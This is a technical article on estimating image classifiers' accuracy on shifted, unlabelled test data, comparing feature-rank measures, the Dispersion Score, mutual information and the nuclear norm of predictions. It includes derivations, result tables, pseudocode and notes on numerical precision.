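Their theorem extends this example to d features, of which r are invariant. The model predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Before weighting, an invariant feature contributes ½ towards the correct class on average. An environmental feature contributes γ in training and −γ in the new domain, where γ is less than ½.

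With weight decay, training gives every invariant feature the same weight α and every environmental feature a smaller weight β, though β is still more than 4γα/3. In the new domain, the invariant features add an average of rα/2 toward the correct label, and the environmental ones subtract (d − r)βγ. The theorem assumes more than r/γ² environmental features, so they subtract more than 4rα/3 and the sum has the wrong sign on average. Accuracy is then at most e^(−r/10), or less than 0.005% for r = 100, even with unlimited training data. A model limited to at most r features keeps only invariant ones and is always correct.

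The theorem describes a severe case in which a great many weak cues all reverse together. It also limits the number of features directly, whereas the nuclear norm only approximates such a limit. The limit must not exceed r, which developers do not know. The theorem therefore supports the reasoning behind ERM-NU but does not guarantee that the method will work.

The main experiments used DomainBed, a benchmark in which models are trained on all but one domain of a dataset and tested on the one left out. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 in the unseen domain. SWAD is a stronger training method that averages weights from many points in training.

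| Dataset | ERM | ERM-NU | SWAD | SWAD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

The penalty helped on every dataset, but the average gain was only 1.7 points over ERM and 0.9 over SWAD. On PACS, the gain over ERM was smaller than the standard error. Shi and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, so differences in setup may explain part of the gains.

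They also varied the penalty strength λ and measured the stable rank of the features on the unseen domain. A stronger penalty lowered the stable rank, while accuracy rose at first and then fell. They attribute the drop to a strong penalty starting to remove invariant features as well. So even within ERM-NU, a lower rank indicates higher accuracy only up to a point.

### Why a smaller feature norm and a larger prediction norm can go together

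ERM-NU is designed to reduce the nuclear norm of the training features, while Deng and colleagues treat a larger nuclear norm of the test predictions as a sign of higher accuracy. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true.

Suppose four test images each have an invariant and an environmental feature, with values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two images belong to class A and the others to class B. One classifier adds the two features and is almost certain of A when the sum is positive and of B when it is negative. The sum is zero for the middle two images, so the classifier gives each class a probability of ½. A second classifier has learned only the invariant feature.

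| Features used | Nuclear norm of features | Nuclear norm of predictions | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2.41 | 75% |
| Invariant only | 2 | 2.83 | 100% |

Dropping the environmental feature halves the feature norm. It also removes the conflict between the two features, which raises the prediction norm to √8 ≈ 2.83, the maximum for four images and two classes. A single feature direction is enough to separate two classes, so the prediction norm can be high even when the features are low-rank.

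Shi and colleagues compare networks trained in different ways, while Deng and colleagues evaluate one network on different test images. For a fixed network, a falling feature norm can accompany falling accuracy. For example, if heavy fog moves all images to nearly the same point in feature space, the norm of the centred features approaches zero and the classes become indistinguishable. ERM-NU avoids this on its training images because the loss would rise, but nothing prevents it on new images.

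### Tests of effective rank as a predictor

Garrido and colleagues tested effective rank on 110 networks, trained by five methods on ImageNet without labels. They measured quality with a linear probe, which keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer on labelled data. Among networks trained by the same method, those with a higher effective rank usually had higher probe accuracy, on ImageNet and on several other datasets. But on photographs of cars, the best network from one method did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy, and they advise against using it to compare networks trained by different methods.

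RankMe does not estimate a classifier's accuracy under shift, even though it was tested on other datasets. It uses features of the original training data, so each network has one value for all test sets, as with a weight norm. The probe in those tests also learns from labels in the new dataset, whereas a deployed classifier keeps its existing last layer.

Later comparisons found weaker relations. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), Spearman's ρ between spectral measures such as RankMe and linear-probe accuracy was 0.22 to 0.46 across six datasets, and the metrics' reliability varied considerably between architectures. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that the order of four networks by effective rank did not match their order by success at detecting disease.

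*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) explains why a higher effective rank can help or hurt a linear readout with a fixed penalty on large weights. The penalty makes weak directions harder to use. Suppose one network's features have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along two directions, and a second network's have 1.2 and 0.8. The effective rank, computed here from the variances, is 1.38 for the first network and 1.96 for the second. With a penalty of 1 and a target of variance 1, the second network has a lower squared error if the target depends only on the weak direction (0.31 versus 0.69), but a higher one if it depends only on the strong direction (0.21 versus 0.13). Each network's spectrum is the same whichever direction the target depends on, so the spectrum alone cannot show which network will have the lower error.

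Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on classifiers trained with labels in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many settings, and all the networks reached 88% to 95% accuracy on ordinary test images. They measured the participation ratio of each class's features on those images. Networks with a higher ratio did better when a linear probe was trained on new classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This consistent relationship is the reverse of ERM-NU's, perhaps because new classes need feature directions that the old ones did not.

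The result did not hold for corrupted images of the original ten classes, the usual setting for estimating accuracy without labels. For those images, Chou and colleagues found that the best predictor was accuracy on ordinary test images, though it was not always reliable.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found a similar link when comparing layers of one network. Through the last layers, the rank of the features fell together with the accuracy of a linear probe on new classes from CIFAR-100. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) found this effect in all its CIFAR-trained networks, but it was much weaker in networks trained on larger ImageNet pictures.

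*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between accuracy and the participation ratio of the final features across 52 ImageNet classifiers, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters. The sign of the correlation depends on the kind of model, since it was −0.96 for eight language models that classify the sentiment of sentences.

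Yadav also added noise to the final features of trained classifiers. In a ResNet18, the participation ratio rose from 9.8 to 228.8 while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. In a DenseNet121, it rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Yadav takes this as evidence that a higher effective dimension causes lower accuracy, but the noise changes both. Random noise spreads over all directions, so it raises the ratio whether or not it affects the predictions much.

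*Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Nuclear-Norm* (2024) applies a normalised nuclear norm to the internal activations of language models. On one collection of text, this norm fell from 0.75 to 0.42 as the size of the Pythia models increased. The comparison does not involve classifier accuracy or distribution shift.

None of these studies tests one unchanged classifier on many shifted test sets and correlates its accuracy with the nuclear norm or effective rank of its features. The closest evidence is conflicting. Accuracy fell as the rank rose in Yadav's noise experiment, but it also fell when varying λ in ERM-NU made the rank too low. There is little basis for using either the nuclear norm or the effective rank to estimate accuracy.

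### The Dispersion Score

Xie and colleagues' Dispersion Score has much stronger evidence. It also measures the spread of the features, but only the spread between predicted classes. The classifier first assigns each of the m test images to a class, which gives up to k clusters. For each cluster j, the method finds the number of images m_j and the average feature vector μ_j. With μ as the average over all images, the score is

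S = log( Σ m_j ||μ_j − μ||² / (k − 1) ).

Suppose a classifier assigns 50 images to each of two classes, with cluster centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The sum is 50 × 9 + 50 × 9 = 900, and S is 6.80. If fog moves the centres to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the sum is 100 and S falls to 4.61.

The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the centred feature matrix with each row replaced by its cluster's centre. The score therefore depends on the scale of the features, and multiplying them by 10 raises it by 4.61 without changing any predictions. The score also rises by 0.69 when the test set doubles in size. Dividing the sum by m corrects for this when comparing test sets of different sizes.

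Xie and colleagues motivate the score with a bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve with the given features. For two equally common classes at distance Δ, this error is at most 0.5/(1 + Δ/4), so the bound falls from 50% at Δ = 0 to 25% at Δ = 4. The bound applies to the true classes, but the score uses predicted ones, so a classifier that confidently puts images in the wrong clusters can have well-separated centres and low accuracy.

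The experiments used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Xie and colleagues computed R² over all corruptions and strengths separately for each of three architectures, and the table gives the averages. Fréchet distance measures how far the test features are from the training features, and ProjNorm compares the weights after fine-tuning on training data with those after fine-tuning on test data.

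| Test sets | Dispersion Score | Average confidence | Fréchet distance | ProjNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.972 | 0.916 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.970 | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.972 |

The average ρ for the Dispersion Score was between 0.987 and 0.990. ProjNorm did slightly better on two of the three collections, but took about 326 seconds per CIFAR-10-C test set, compared with 11 for the Dispersion Score. The Fréchet distance did worse because test sets equally far from the training data can differ greatly in difficulty. For one network, two test sets had distances of 223.36 and 224.04 but accuracies of 61% and 47%.

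The score could also estimate accuracy on balanced data from test sets in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Including the cluster sizes m_j in the formula raised R² for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C from 0.675 to 0.959. In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, the score still predicted accuracy well with only 50 images per test set.

The predicted classes also matter, because replacing them with clusters from k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using the classifier, made the score less accurate, especially with many classes. Xie and colleagues also tested compactness, which measures how close images are to their own cluster centre, and found it largely unrelated to error. This is probably because features become compact both when a network separates the classes well and when all images collapse towards one point.

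These results all compare test sets for a fixed model, and all the shifts are artificial corruptions. Yu and colleagues include the Dispersion Score in their benchmark of many architectures, where its dependence on feature scale becomes a problem that did not arise in the original experiments.

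## Why the nuclear norm of the predictions should follow accuracy

Rescaling a network's weights or features without changing its outputs can change their norms, but it leaves the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix P the same. Each row of P adds up to one, which limits the norm's size. Within that limit, the norm rises with confidence, which is how close each prediction is to putting all probability on one class, and with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions as a whole are spread over the classes. Both tend to fall along with accuracy when the data shift.

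### From training models to scoring them

The idea comes from a training method that Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity* for adapting classifiers to a new domain with only unlabelled images from it. A common approach was to minimise the entropy of the predictions on those images. The entropy of a row of probabilities p is −Σ p_j log p_j, which is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes have the same. Minimising it makes the network more certain, but Cui and colleagues point out that it also tends to push uncertain images into common classes, because an uncertain image usually has more neighbours from common classes than from rare ones. In the extreme case, a network reaches zero entropy by putting every image in the same class.

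Their method instead minimises

L − (λ/B) ||P||_*,

where L is the usual loss on labelled images from the old domain, P is the prediction matrix for a batch of B unlabelled images, and λ sets the strength of the second term. They compared it with entropy minimisation and with maximising the Frobenius norm of P. The table gives accuracy in percent on two collections of everyday objects, Office-31 and Office-Home, and on the ten animal classes of a third collection, I2AwA, for which the network had no labelled images.

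| Added training term | Office-31 | Office-Home | I2AwA, unlabelled classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 46.1 | 21.0 |
| Lower entropy | 83.8 | 64.5 | 7.2 |
| Higher Frobenius norm | 84.0 | 64.5 | 9.2 |
| Higher nuclear norm | 87.1 | 67.9 | 39.7 |

All three terms make the predictions more confident, but only the nuclear norm also spreads them over more classes. The difference is largest on the ten animal classes, where the other two terms did worse than adding no term.

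In 2023, Deng and colleagues turned this training objective into a measurement by computing the norm of a fixed model's predictions on each unlabelled test set. The norm's success as a training objective does not guarantee that it will track accuracy. A network can raise the norm by spreading its predictions over the wrong classes. Cui and colleagues rely on the loss L to penalise such mistakes during training, but nothing penalises them when the norm is only used to measure a finished model. For the same reason, the norm is probably a poor guide to the accuracy of any model trained to maximise it on the test images.

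### Predictions that pile up on a few classes

Deng and colleagues observed that when the features of shifted images collapse into a few clusters, the classifier assigns most images to some classes and few to others. To check whether this imbalance accompanies lower accuracy, they computed the entropy of the shares of images assigned to each class for four ImageNet models (ViT, BEiT, DenseNet and ResNet152-BiT) on the 95 test sets of ImageNet-C. Spearman's ρ between this entropy and accuracy was above 0.950 for every model, although the entropy uses only the predicted classes, not the confidence in them.

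On balanced test data, this relation has a simple cause. Each ImageNet-C test set has 50 images of each class. Let q_j be the share of images that the classifier assigns to class j, while the true share is 1/k. The share of images it correctly assigns to class j cannot exceed either number, so

accuracy ≤ Σ min(q_j, 1/k).

A classifier that uses only half of the classes can therefore be right at most half of the time. But predictions can be spread evenly across the classes and still be wrong. Part of the high correlation comes from the graded strengths of the corruptions, because any quantity that changes steadily with the strength will correlate with accuracy. The result is thus weaker evidence that the nuclear norm predicts accuracy under other kinds of shift.

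In their 2025 extension, Deng and colleagues measure dispersity by the entropy of the average row of P instead of the entropy of the class counts. This entropy reaches its maximum, log k, when the predictions are certain and evenly spread across the classes, but also when every row gives all classes the same probability. It therefore has to be used with a measure of confidence to distinguish a classifier that separates the classes from one that does not.

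### How the norm combines confidence and dispersity

Like any nuclear norm, ||P||_* lies between ||P||_F and √d ||P||_F, where d is the smaller of n and k. The lower bound holds because the singular values are never negative, so the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares. The upper bound holds because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of their sum is at most d times the sum of their squares.

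The prediction matrix has a further bound because its entries are probabilities. A probability squared is never more than the probability itself, so the squares in each row add up to at most 1, and ||P||_F is at most √n. It reaches √n only if every row puts all its probability on one class. Together,

||P||_F ≤ ||P||_* ≤ √d ||P||_F ≤ √(dn).

The last term is the upper bound used in the normalised score S = ||P||_*/√(dn). The same inequalities split the score into a product:

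S = (||P||_F / √n) × (||P||_* / (√d ||P||_F)).

The first factor measures confidence. It is the square root of the rows' average sum of squares, and it ranges from 1/√k when every row is uniform to 1 when every row puts all its probability on one class. The second factor measures how even the singular values are, and it ranges from 1/√d to 1. If there are at least as many images as classes, the score lies between 1/k and 1.

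Cui and colleagues interpret the bounds in a similar way, but two of their steps are only approximate. One is their claim that the Frobenius norm and the entropy move in strictly opposite directions. Both measures rate a prediction as most confident when it puts all the probability on one class, but they can rank other predictions differently. The row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is more confident than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) by the Frobenius norm, because its sum of squares is larger (0.52 against 0.50), but less confident by entropy, because its entropy is higher (0.94 against 0.69).

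The other approximation is to use the nuclear norm in place of the rank, which is about the number of classes in use when predictions are nearly certain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Equity of Nuclear Norm Maximization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the norm also depends on how evenly the predictions are spread across those classes. Suppose a classifier sorts four images into two classes with full certainty. The rank is 2 whether it splits them three to one or two to two, but the norm is 2.73 for the first split and 2.83 for the second.

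They also prove that the norm is highest when predictions are certain and balanced across classes. The norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the set of allowed prediction matrices at a corner, and the corners are the matrices in which every row has a single 1. If n_j images go to class j, the norm of such a matrix is Σ √n_j. Moving an image from a larger class to a smaller one raises this sum if their sizes differ by at least two, because the square root grows more slowly at larger values. The sum is therefore highest when the classes are as equal in size as possible.

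### Certain predictions and balanced predictions

Two special cases make the score easier to interpret. Both assume at least as many images as classes, so d = k.

In the first, every prediction is fully confident, and class j receives a share q_j of the images. Each column of P then has nq_j ones, and no two columns have a 1 in the same row. PᵀP is therefore diagonal with entries nq_j, and the singular values are √(nq_j). Dividing their sum by √(kn) gives

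S = Σ √(q_j / k).

This sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions, here the predicted class shares and equal shares of 1/k. The score is highest when the predicted classes are equal in size, so even a perfect classifier scores below 1 if the true classes differ in size.

In the other case, the classifier predicts each class equally often. Every row gives the predicted class a probability c and divides the rest evenly, so each other class gets e = (1 − c)/(k − 1). P then consists of n/k copies of a k × k matrix M with c on the diagonal and e elsewhere. One eigenvalue of M is 1, because its rows add up to one, and the other k − 1 eigenvalues are c − e. As c is at least 1/k, none of them is negative, and the singular values of P are these numbers multiplied by √(n/k). Their sum is

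√(n/k) × (1 + (k − 1)(c − e)) = √(n/k) × kc = c√(kn),

and dividing by √(kn) gives S = c.

The table works through both cases for four classes.

| Predictions | Confidence factor | Evenness factor | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, spread evenly over four classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain, spread evenly over two classes | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Certain, all in one class | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced, c = 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
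| Every row uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Average confidence is 1 in each of the top three rows, although the highest possible accuracies on balanced data are 100%, 50% and 25%. The score falls from row to row because of the evenness factor, which the score in *MANO* lacks. The *MANO* score takes the fourth power of every entry in a matrix of normalised outputs, so it depends only on how uncertain the individual predictions are and is the same for all three rows.

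However, the score does not fall in proportion to accuracy. If a classifier is fully confident in every prediction and spreads its predictions evenly over m of k classes, its score is √(m/k), but its accuracy on balanced data is at most m/k. Mild unevenness barely affects the score. If the shares of predictions across four classes are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, accuracy can be at most 90%, but S is 0.995. When predictions are only slightly uneven, differences in score between test sets must therefore come mostly from confidence.

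For balanced predictions, S equals the average confidence. If the classifier is also calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its predicted class a probability of 0.7, S also equals its accuracy. If the classifier is overconfident, S is higher than its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on source data are rarely calibrated on a new domain.

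Even for calibrated and balanced predictions, S can differ from accuracy if some images are easier than others. Suppose the classifier is certain about half of the images in each of four classes and gives uniform predictions for the rest. Its average confidence and expected accuracy are both 0.625 if the certain predictions are right and the others are guesses. The singular values are √(n/4) once and √(n/8) three times, so S = (1 + 3/√2)/4 ≈ 0.78. With a confidence of 0.625 on every image, S would be 0.625. S can therefore follow accuracy closely even when its value differs from the accuracy by many percentage points.

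### Mistakes that leave the norm unchanged

The nuclear norm does not depend on which column belongs to which class. Reordering the columns of P means multiplying it by a permutation matrix Π, and

(PΠ)(PΠ)ᵀ = PΠΠᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ,

so the singular values stay the same. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 25 photographs each of cats, dogs, horses and cows with full certainty. Its accuracy is 100% and S = 1. If it now calls every cat a dog, every dog a horse, every horse a cow and every cow a cat, its accuracy is 0% and S is still 1.

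A network trained on labelled photographs is unlikely to mix up all its classes in this way. However, reordering the rows does not change S either. If the classifier assigns the same 100 photographs to the four classes at random, with 25 in each and full certainty, S is again 1, while the expected accuracy is 25%. A more realistic example is a classifier that confidently sorts the images by background instead of by animal, into groups of similar size.

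Deng and colleagues report mistakes of this kind on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that controls for background, rotation and viewpoint. Their models often misclassified its images with high confidence, which gave high nuclear norms, and they suggest that this is why ObjectNet did not fall on the line fitted to the corrupted test sets. Average confidence and the entropy of the class shares have the same problem, because reordering the rows or columns doesn't change them either.

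### What the score has to assume about the shift

Garg and colleagues make precise the earlier point that no label-free method works under every shift. Suppose we know the full source distribution of inputs and labels, p_S(x, y), and the target distribution of inputs, p_T(x), which is far more than n unlabelled images provide. Garg and colleagues show that these two distributions determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if they also determine p_T(y|x), the probability of each label for a given target input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target data.

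One direction of the proof is immediate, because p_T(x) and p_T(y|x) together determine the error of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for p_T(y|x) that both fit what is known. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a lower probability. This classifier has a higher error under the first candidate than under the second, so what is known does not determine its accuracy.

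A method that is right under one kind of shift can therefore be wrong under another. Garg and colleagues show this for covariate shift and label shift with inputs from two bell-shaped distributions. The chest X-rays from earlier give a simpler example. In the training data, 10% of patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without, and the classifier predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. About 17% of the training X-rays have a shadow, and 47% of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia. Later, the share of X-rays with a shadow rises to 45%.

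If the cause is an epidemic, this is label shift. Half of the patients now have pneumonia, and the accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%. If other clinics have instead started to refer patients because of a shadow, this is covariate shift. Then 47% of patients with a shadow still have pneumonia and 98% of patients without one still don't, so the accuracy is 0.45 × 47% + 0.55 × 98%, or about 75%. The X-rays are the same in both cases, so the predictions and their nuclear norm are too.

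Assuming covariate shift is enough to determine accuracy only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. ImageNet-C contains heavily blurred photographs, which do not occur in ordinary ImageNet, so the assumption alone cannot explain why the nuclear norm works there. For the score to follow accuracy, the set of classes must also stay the same and there must be no strong label shift, as Deng and colleagues assume. In addition, the classifier must still give each group of images the right label, and its mistakes must come with lower confidence or with predictions concentrated in a few classes.

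*MANO* offers a reason why mistakes might come with lower confidence. A logit is the last layer's output for a class before the softmax, and its size is proportional to the distance between the image's features and a boundary for that class. If the boundaries run through regions with few images (the low-density assumption), an image far from them is probably classified correctly. Misclassified images do tend to lie closer to a boundary. But the low-density assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. A shift can move many images far onto the wrong side of a boundary.

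To describe such errors, *MANO* treats each logit as the sum of an ideal value and a bias ε_k. It proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the ideal probabilities p and the predicted ones, is at most

Σ p_k (max_l ε_l − ε_k).

For example, let the ideal probabilities be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A bias of 2 on the first class gives a bound of 0.4, while the same bias on the third class gives 1.8. A bias towards the likely class makes the classifier overconfident without changing its decision, but a bias towards an unlikely class can change the decision. Here, a bias larger than about 2.1 on the third class would do so, and a still larger one would make the classifier confident in the wrong class. Methods based on logits therefore have to assume that the bias is limited in size and mostly preserves the order of the classes, an assumption that unlabelled data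 alone cannot confirm.

### Mutual information as an alternative

The nuclear norm is not the only measure that rises with both confidence and dispersity. Deng and colleagues also test mutual information, which researchers have used since the early 1990s to train classifiers without labels. It is the entropy of the average row of P minus the average entropy of the rows:

MI = H((1/n) Σ P_i) − (1/n) Σ H(P_i),

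where P_i is the ith row and H is the entropy. The first term is large if the predictions as a whole cover the classes evenly, and the second is small if the single predictions are confident. MI ranges from 0 to log k, and like the nuclear norm it is highest for certain predictions spread evenly over all classes.

MI and the nuclear norm differ at the low end. MI is 0 both when all predictions fall in one class with full certainty and when every row is uniform. With four classes, the nuclear norm is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although both classifiers do no better than chance on balanced data. With 1,000 classes, the scores are 0.03 and 0.001, so the difference matters mainly when there are few classes.

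Deng and colleagues compared the measures on corrupted versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives each measure's Spearman's ρ with accuracy across test sets, computed for each model and then averaged over six models for ImageNet and three each for CIFAR-10 and CUB-200.

| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative entropy | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.885 |
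| Mutual information | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of dispersity, because MI is the average negative entropy plus the entropy of the average row. Adding the second term raised ρ from 0.885 to 0.995 on the bird photographs, while ρ on CIFAR-10 had little room to rise.

The nuclear norm did best on all three collections, but its lead over MI was at most 0.007, and each average covers only a few models. The results are much clearer evidence for measures that combine confidence and dispersity than for the nuclear norm in particular. MI is also simpler to compute because it needs only sums and logarithms, not singular values.

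## Computing the score and turning it into an accuracy estimate

Computing the score requires running the classifier once on the unlabelled test images. To turn the score into an accuracy estimate, developers also need labelled images from the source distribution, which they alter in known ways and use to fit a line relating the score to accuracy. The pseudocode below covers both steps.

```
function score(images, classes, T = 0.4):
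    k = number of classes kept
    G = k × k matrix of zeros, in double precision
    n = 0
    for each batch of images:
        Z = logits of the batch, only the columns in classes
        P = softmax(Z / T), row by row, in double precision
        G = G + PᵀP
        n = n + number of rows of P
    λ = eigenvalues of G, with negative values set to 0
    return sum(√λ) / √(min(n, k) × n)

function fit_line(labelled sets):
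    for each set i:
        x[i] = log_odds(score of set i)
        y[i] = log_odds(accuracy on set i)
    return a and b of the least-squares line y = a + b·x

estimate = inverse_log_odds(a + b × log_odds(score of test set))
```

### Classes and temperature

The test set may contain only some of the classes the model was trained to predict. ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet covers 113. For these two sets, Deng and colleagues keep only the logits of the shared classes before applying the softmax. A classifier that labelled every ImageNet-R image correctly and with certainty can then score as high as 1, whereas with all 1,000 columns in the prediction matrix it would score at most √(200/1,000) ≈ 0.45.

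The classes to keep must be chosen from knowledge of the test set, because dropping those the model rarely predicts would hide the concentration that the score should detect. Removing classes also makes the task easier, because the model can no longer confuse a shared class with a missing one. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore keep only the source images from the shared classes and only the model's outputs for those classes. The same precaution makes sense for the nuclear norm, so a line for ImageNet-R should be fitted to 200-class calibration sets.

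The next step is to divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the predictions. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01 at T = 0.4. The accuracy doesn't change, because the order of the classes stays the same.

Deng and colleagues use T = 0.4, which they chose by trial and error rather than from theory. They found that a small temperature improved the correlation with accuracy for all the scores they compared, and that the results were stable for T between 0.2 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, every prediction becomes fully certain, and the score depends only on how many images fall in each predicted class. At a very high T, every prediction becomes uniform, and the score is 1/k for every test set. These extremes suggest that the temperature controls how much the score depends on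 confidence and how much on dispersity.

Temperature scaling also divides the logits by a constant, but it chooses the constant to make confidence match accuracy. An overconfident network needs a constant above 1 for this, so it is not a substitute for 0.4. Whichever value developers choose, they have to use it for both the calibration sets and the test set.

Some services return probabilities but not logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the row's new sum gives the same result as applying the temperature to the logits. Classes can be removed by dropping their probabilities and dividing the rest by their sum. Neither method works if a service returns only the five most likely classes.

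### Computing the norm

The direct method is a singular value decomposition of P. Cui and colleagues report that the computation required is proportional to the smaller of n²k and nk². For the 50,000 images and 1,000 classes of an ImageNet-C test set, nk² is 5 × 10¹⁰. That is a thousand times the number of entries in P, and computing mutual information takes only one pass through those entries. The decomposition is still modest compared with the computation needed to run a large network on 50,000 images. Deng and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

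Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At 50,000 × 1,000, P takes 400 megabytes in double precision, and its size grows with the number of images. The pseudocode avoids storing P by using the Gram matrix PᵀP, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of P. Each entry of PᵀP is a sum over images, so the Gram matrix of the whole test set is the sum of the Gram matrices of its batches. The sum is always k × k, which takes 8 megabytes for 1,000 classes.

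The drawback is a loss of precision, because forming the Gram matrix squares the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest (Carson, Ma and Shao, 2026, *Mixed precision thin SVD algorithms based on the Gram matrix*). If a matrix has singular values 1 and 10⁻⁵, its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 10⁻¹⁰. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷ are far larger than the second eigenvalue. The computed value may be 10⁻⁷, whose square root is about 30 times too large, or it may be negative and have no real square root. The pseudocode therefore sets negative eigenvalues to zero.

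One such error hardly matters, but the nuclear norm sums all the singular values, so such errors can accumulate. The risk is greatest when there are many classes and nearly all the predictions fall in one of them. With 1,000 classes, the true score is then about 0.03, and 999 errors of this size could add about 0.01.

Carson and colleagues propose forming the Gram matrix and finding its eigenvalues in higher precision than the data. In double precision, the errors in the example above fall to about 10⁻¹⁶ in the eigenvalues and 10⁻⁸ in the singular values, far too little to affect the score. The usual alternative is a QR factorisation, which writes P as the product of a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a k × k matrix R. R has the same singular values as P, so they can be computed from R without squaring them. Carson and colleagues found their Gram-based method more than 10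 times as fast as such standard methods on a single processor, and about twice as fast on distributed systems. They timed full decompositions of tall matrices and did not time softmax outputs.

Inverting products of this kind can cause worse problems. *COALA* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, reports runtime errors and large numerical errors from such inversions. The nuclear norm needs no inverse, so the computation will usually finish even when the precision is too low, and the user gets no warning that the score is wrong.

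Storing P in low precision adds much less error to the score than multiplying it in low precision. If rounding changes each entry by at most a fraction u of its value, the error matrix's Frobenius norm is at most u√n. Its nuclear norm is then at most u√(dn), where d is the smaller of n and k, so the score changes by at most u. This bound is about 0.0005 in half precision and less than 0.0000001 in single. *Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (2023) similarly reports that converting a matrix from double to single precision can raise its smallest singular value from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸ but mostly leaves the large ones intact.

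### Why the average over batches is a different number

Cui and colleagues compute the norm separately for each training batch. If someone reuses such code to score a test set, the average of the batch scores can differ from the score of the whole set, because it depends on the order of the images. Suppose a classifier is certain about four images, two of class A and two of class B. The normalised score of all four is 1. If the images are split into two batches with one image of each class, the average is also 1. If one batch holds both A images and the other both B images, each batch scores 0.71, so the average is 0.71.

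With many classes, averaging scores over small batches also hides whether predictions are concentrated in some of the classes. Suppose a classifier is certain of every prediction and spreads 50,000 images evenly over only 500 of 1,000 classes. Its score is 0.71, compared with 1 if it used all the classes. In random batches of 64 images, few images share a predicted class in either case, so the average scores are about 0.96 and 0.98. Summing the Gram matrices over batches takes no more memory and gives the exact score.

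### The size of the test set

Dividing by √(min(n, k) × n) makes scores comparable, though not perfectly, across test sets of different sizes. If there are fewer images than classes, the upper bound is n, and the score can reach 1 only if every image falls in a different class, so even a perfect classifier rarely scores 1. The table gives the approximate expected score of a classifier that is always right and fully certain, for images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes.

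| Images | Images per class | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 1.00 |

The score is lowest when there are as many images as classes, because reaching the upper bound would then require exactly one image per class, and a random draw leaves about 37% of the classes empty. Accuracy is 100% in every row, so a line fitted on sets of 50,000 images would badly misestimate accuracy on a test set of 1,000.

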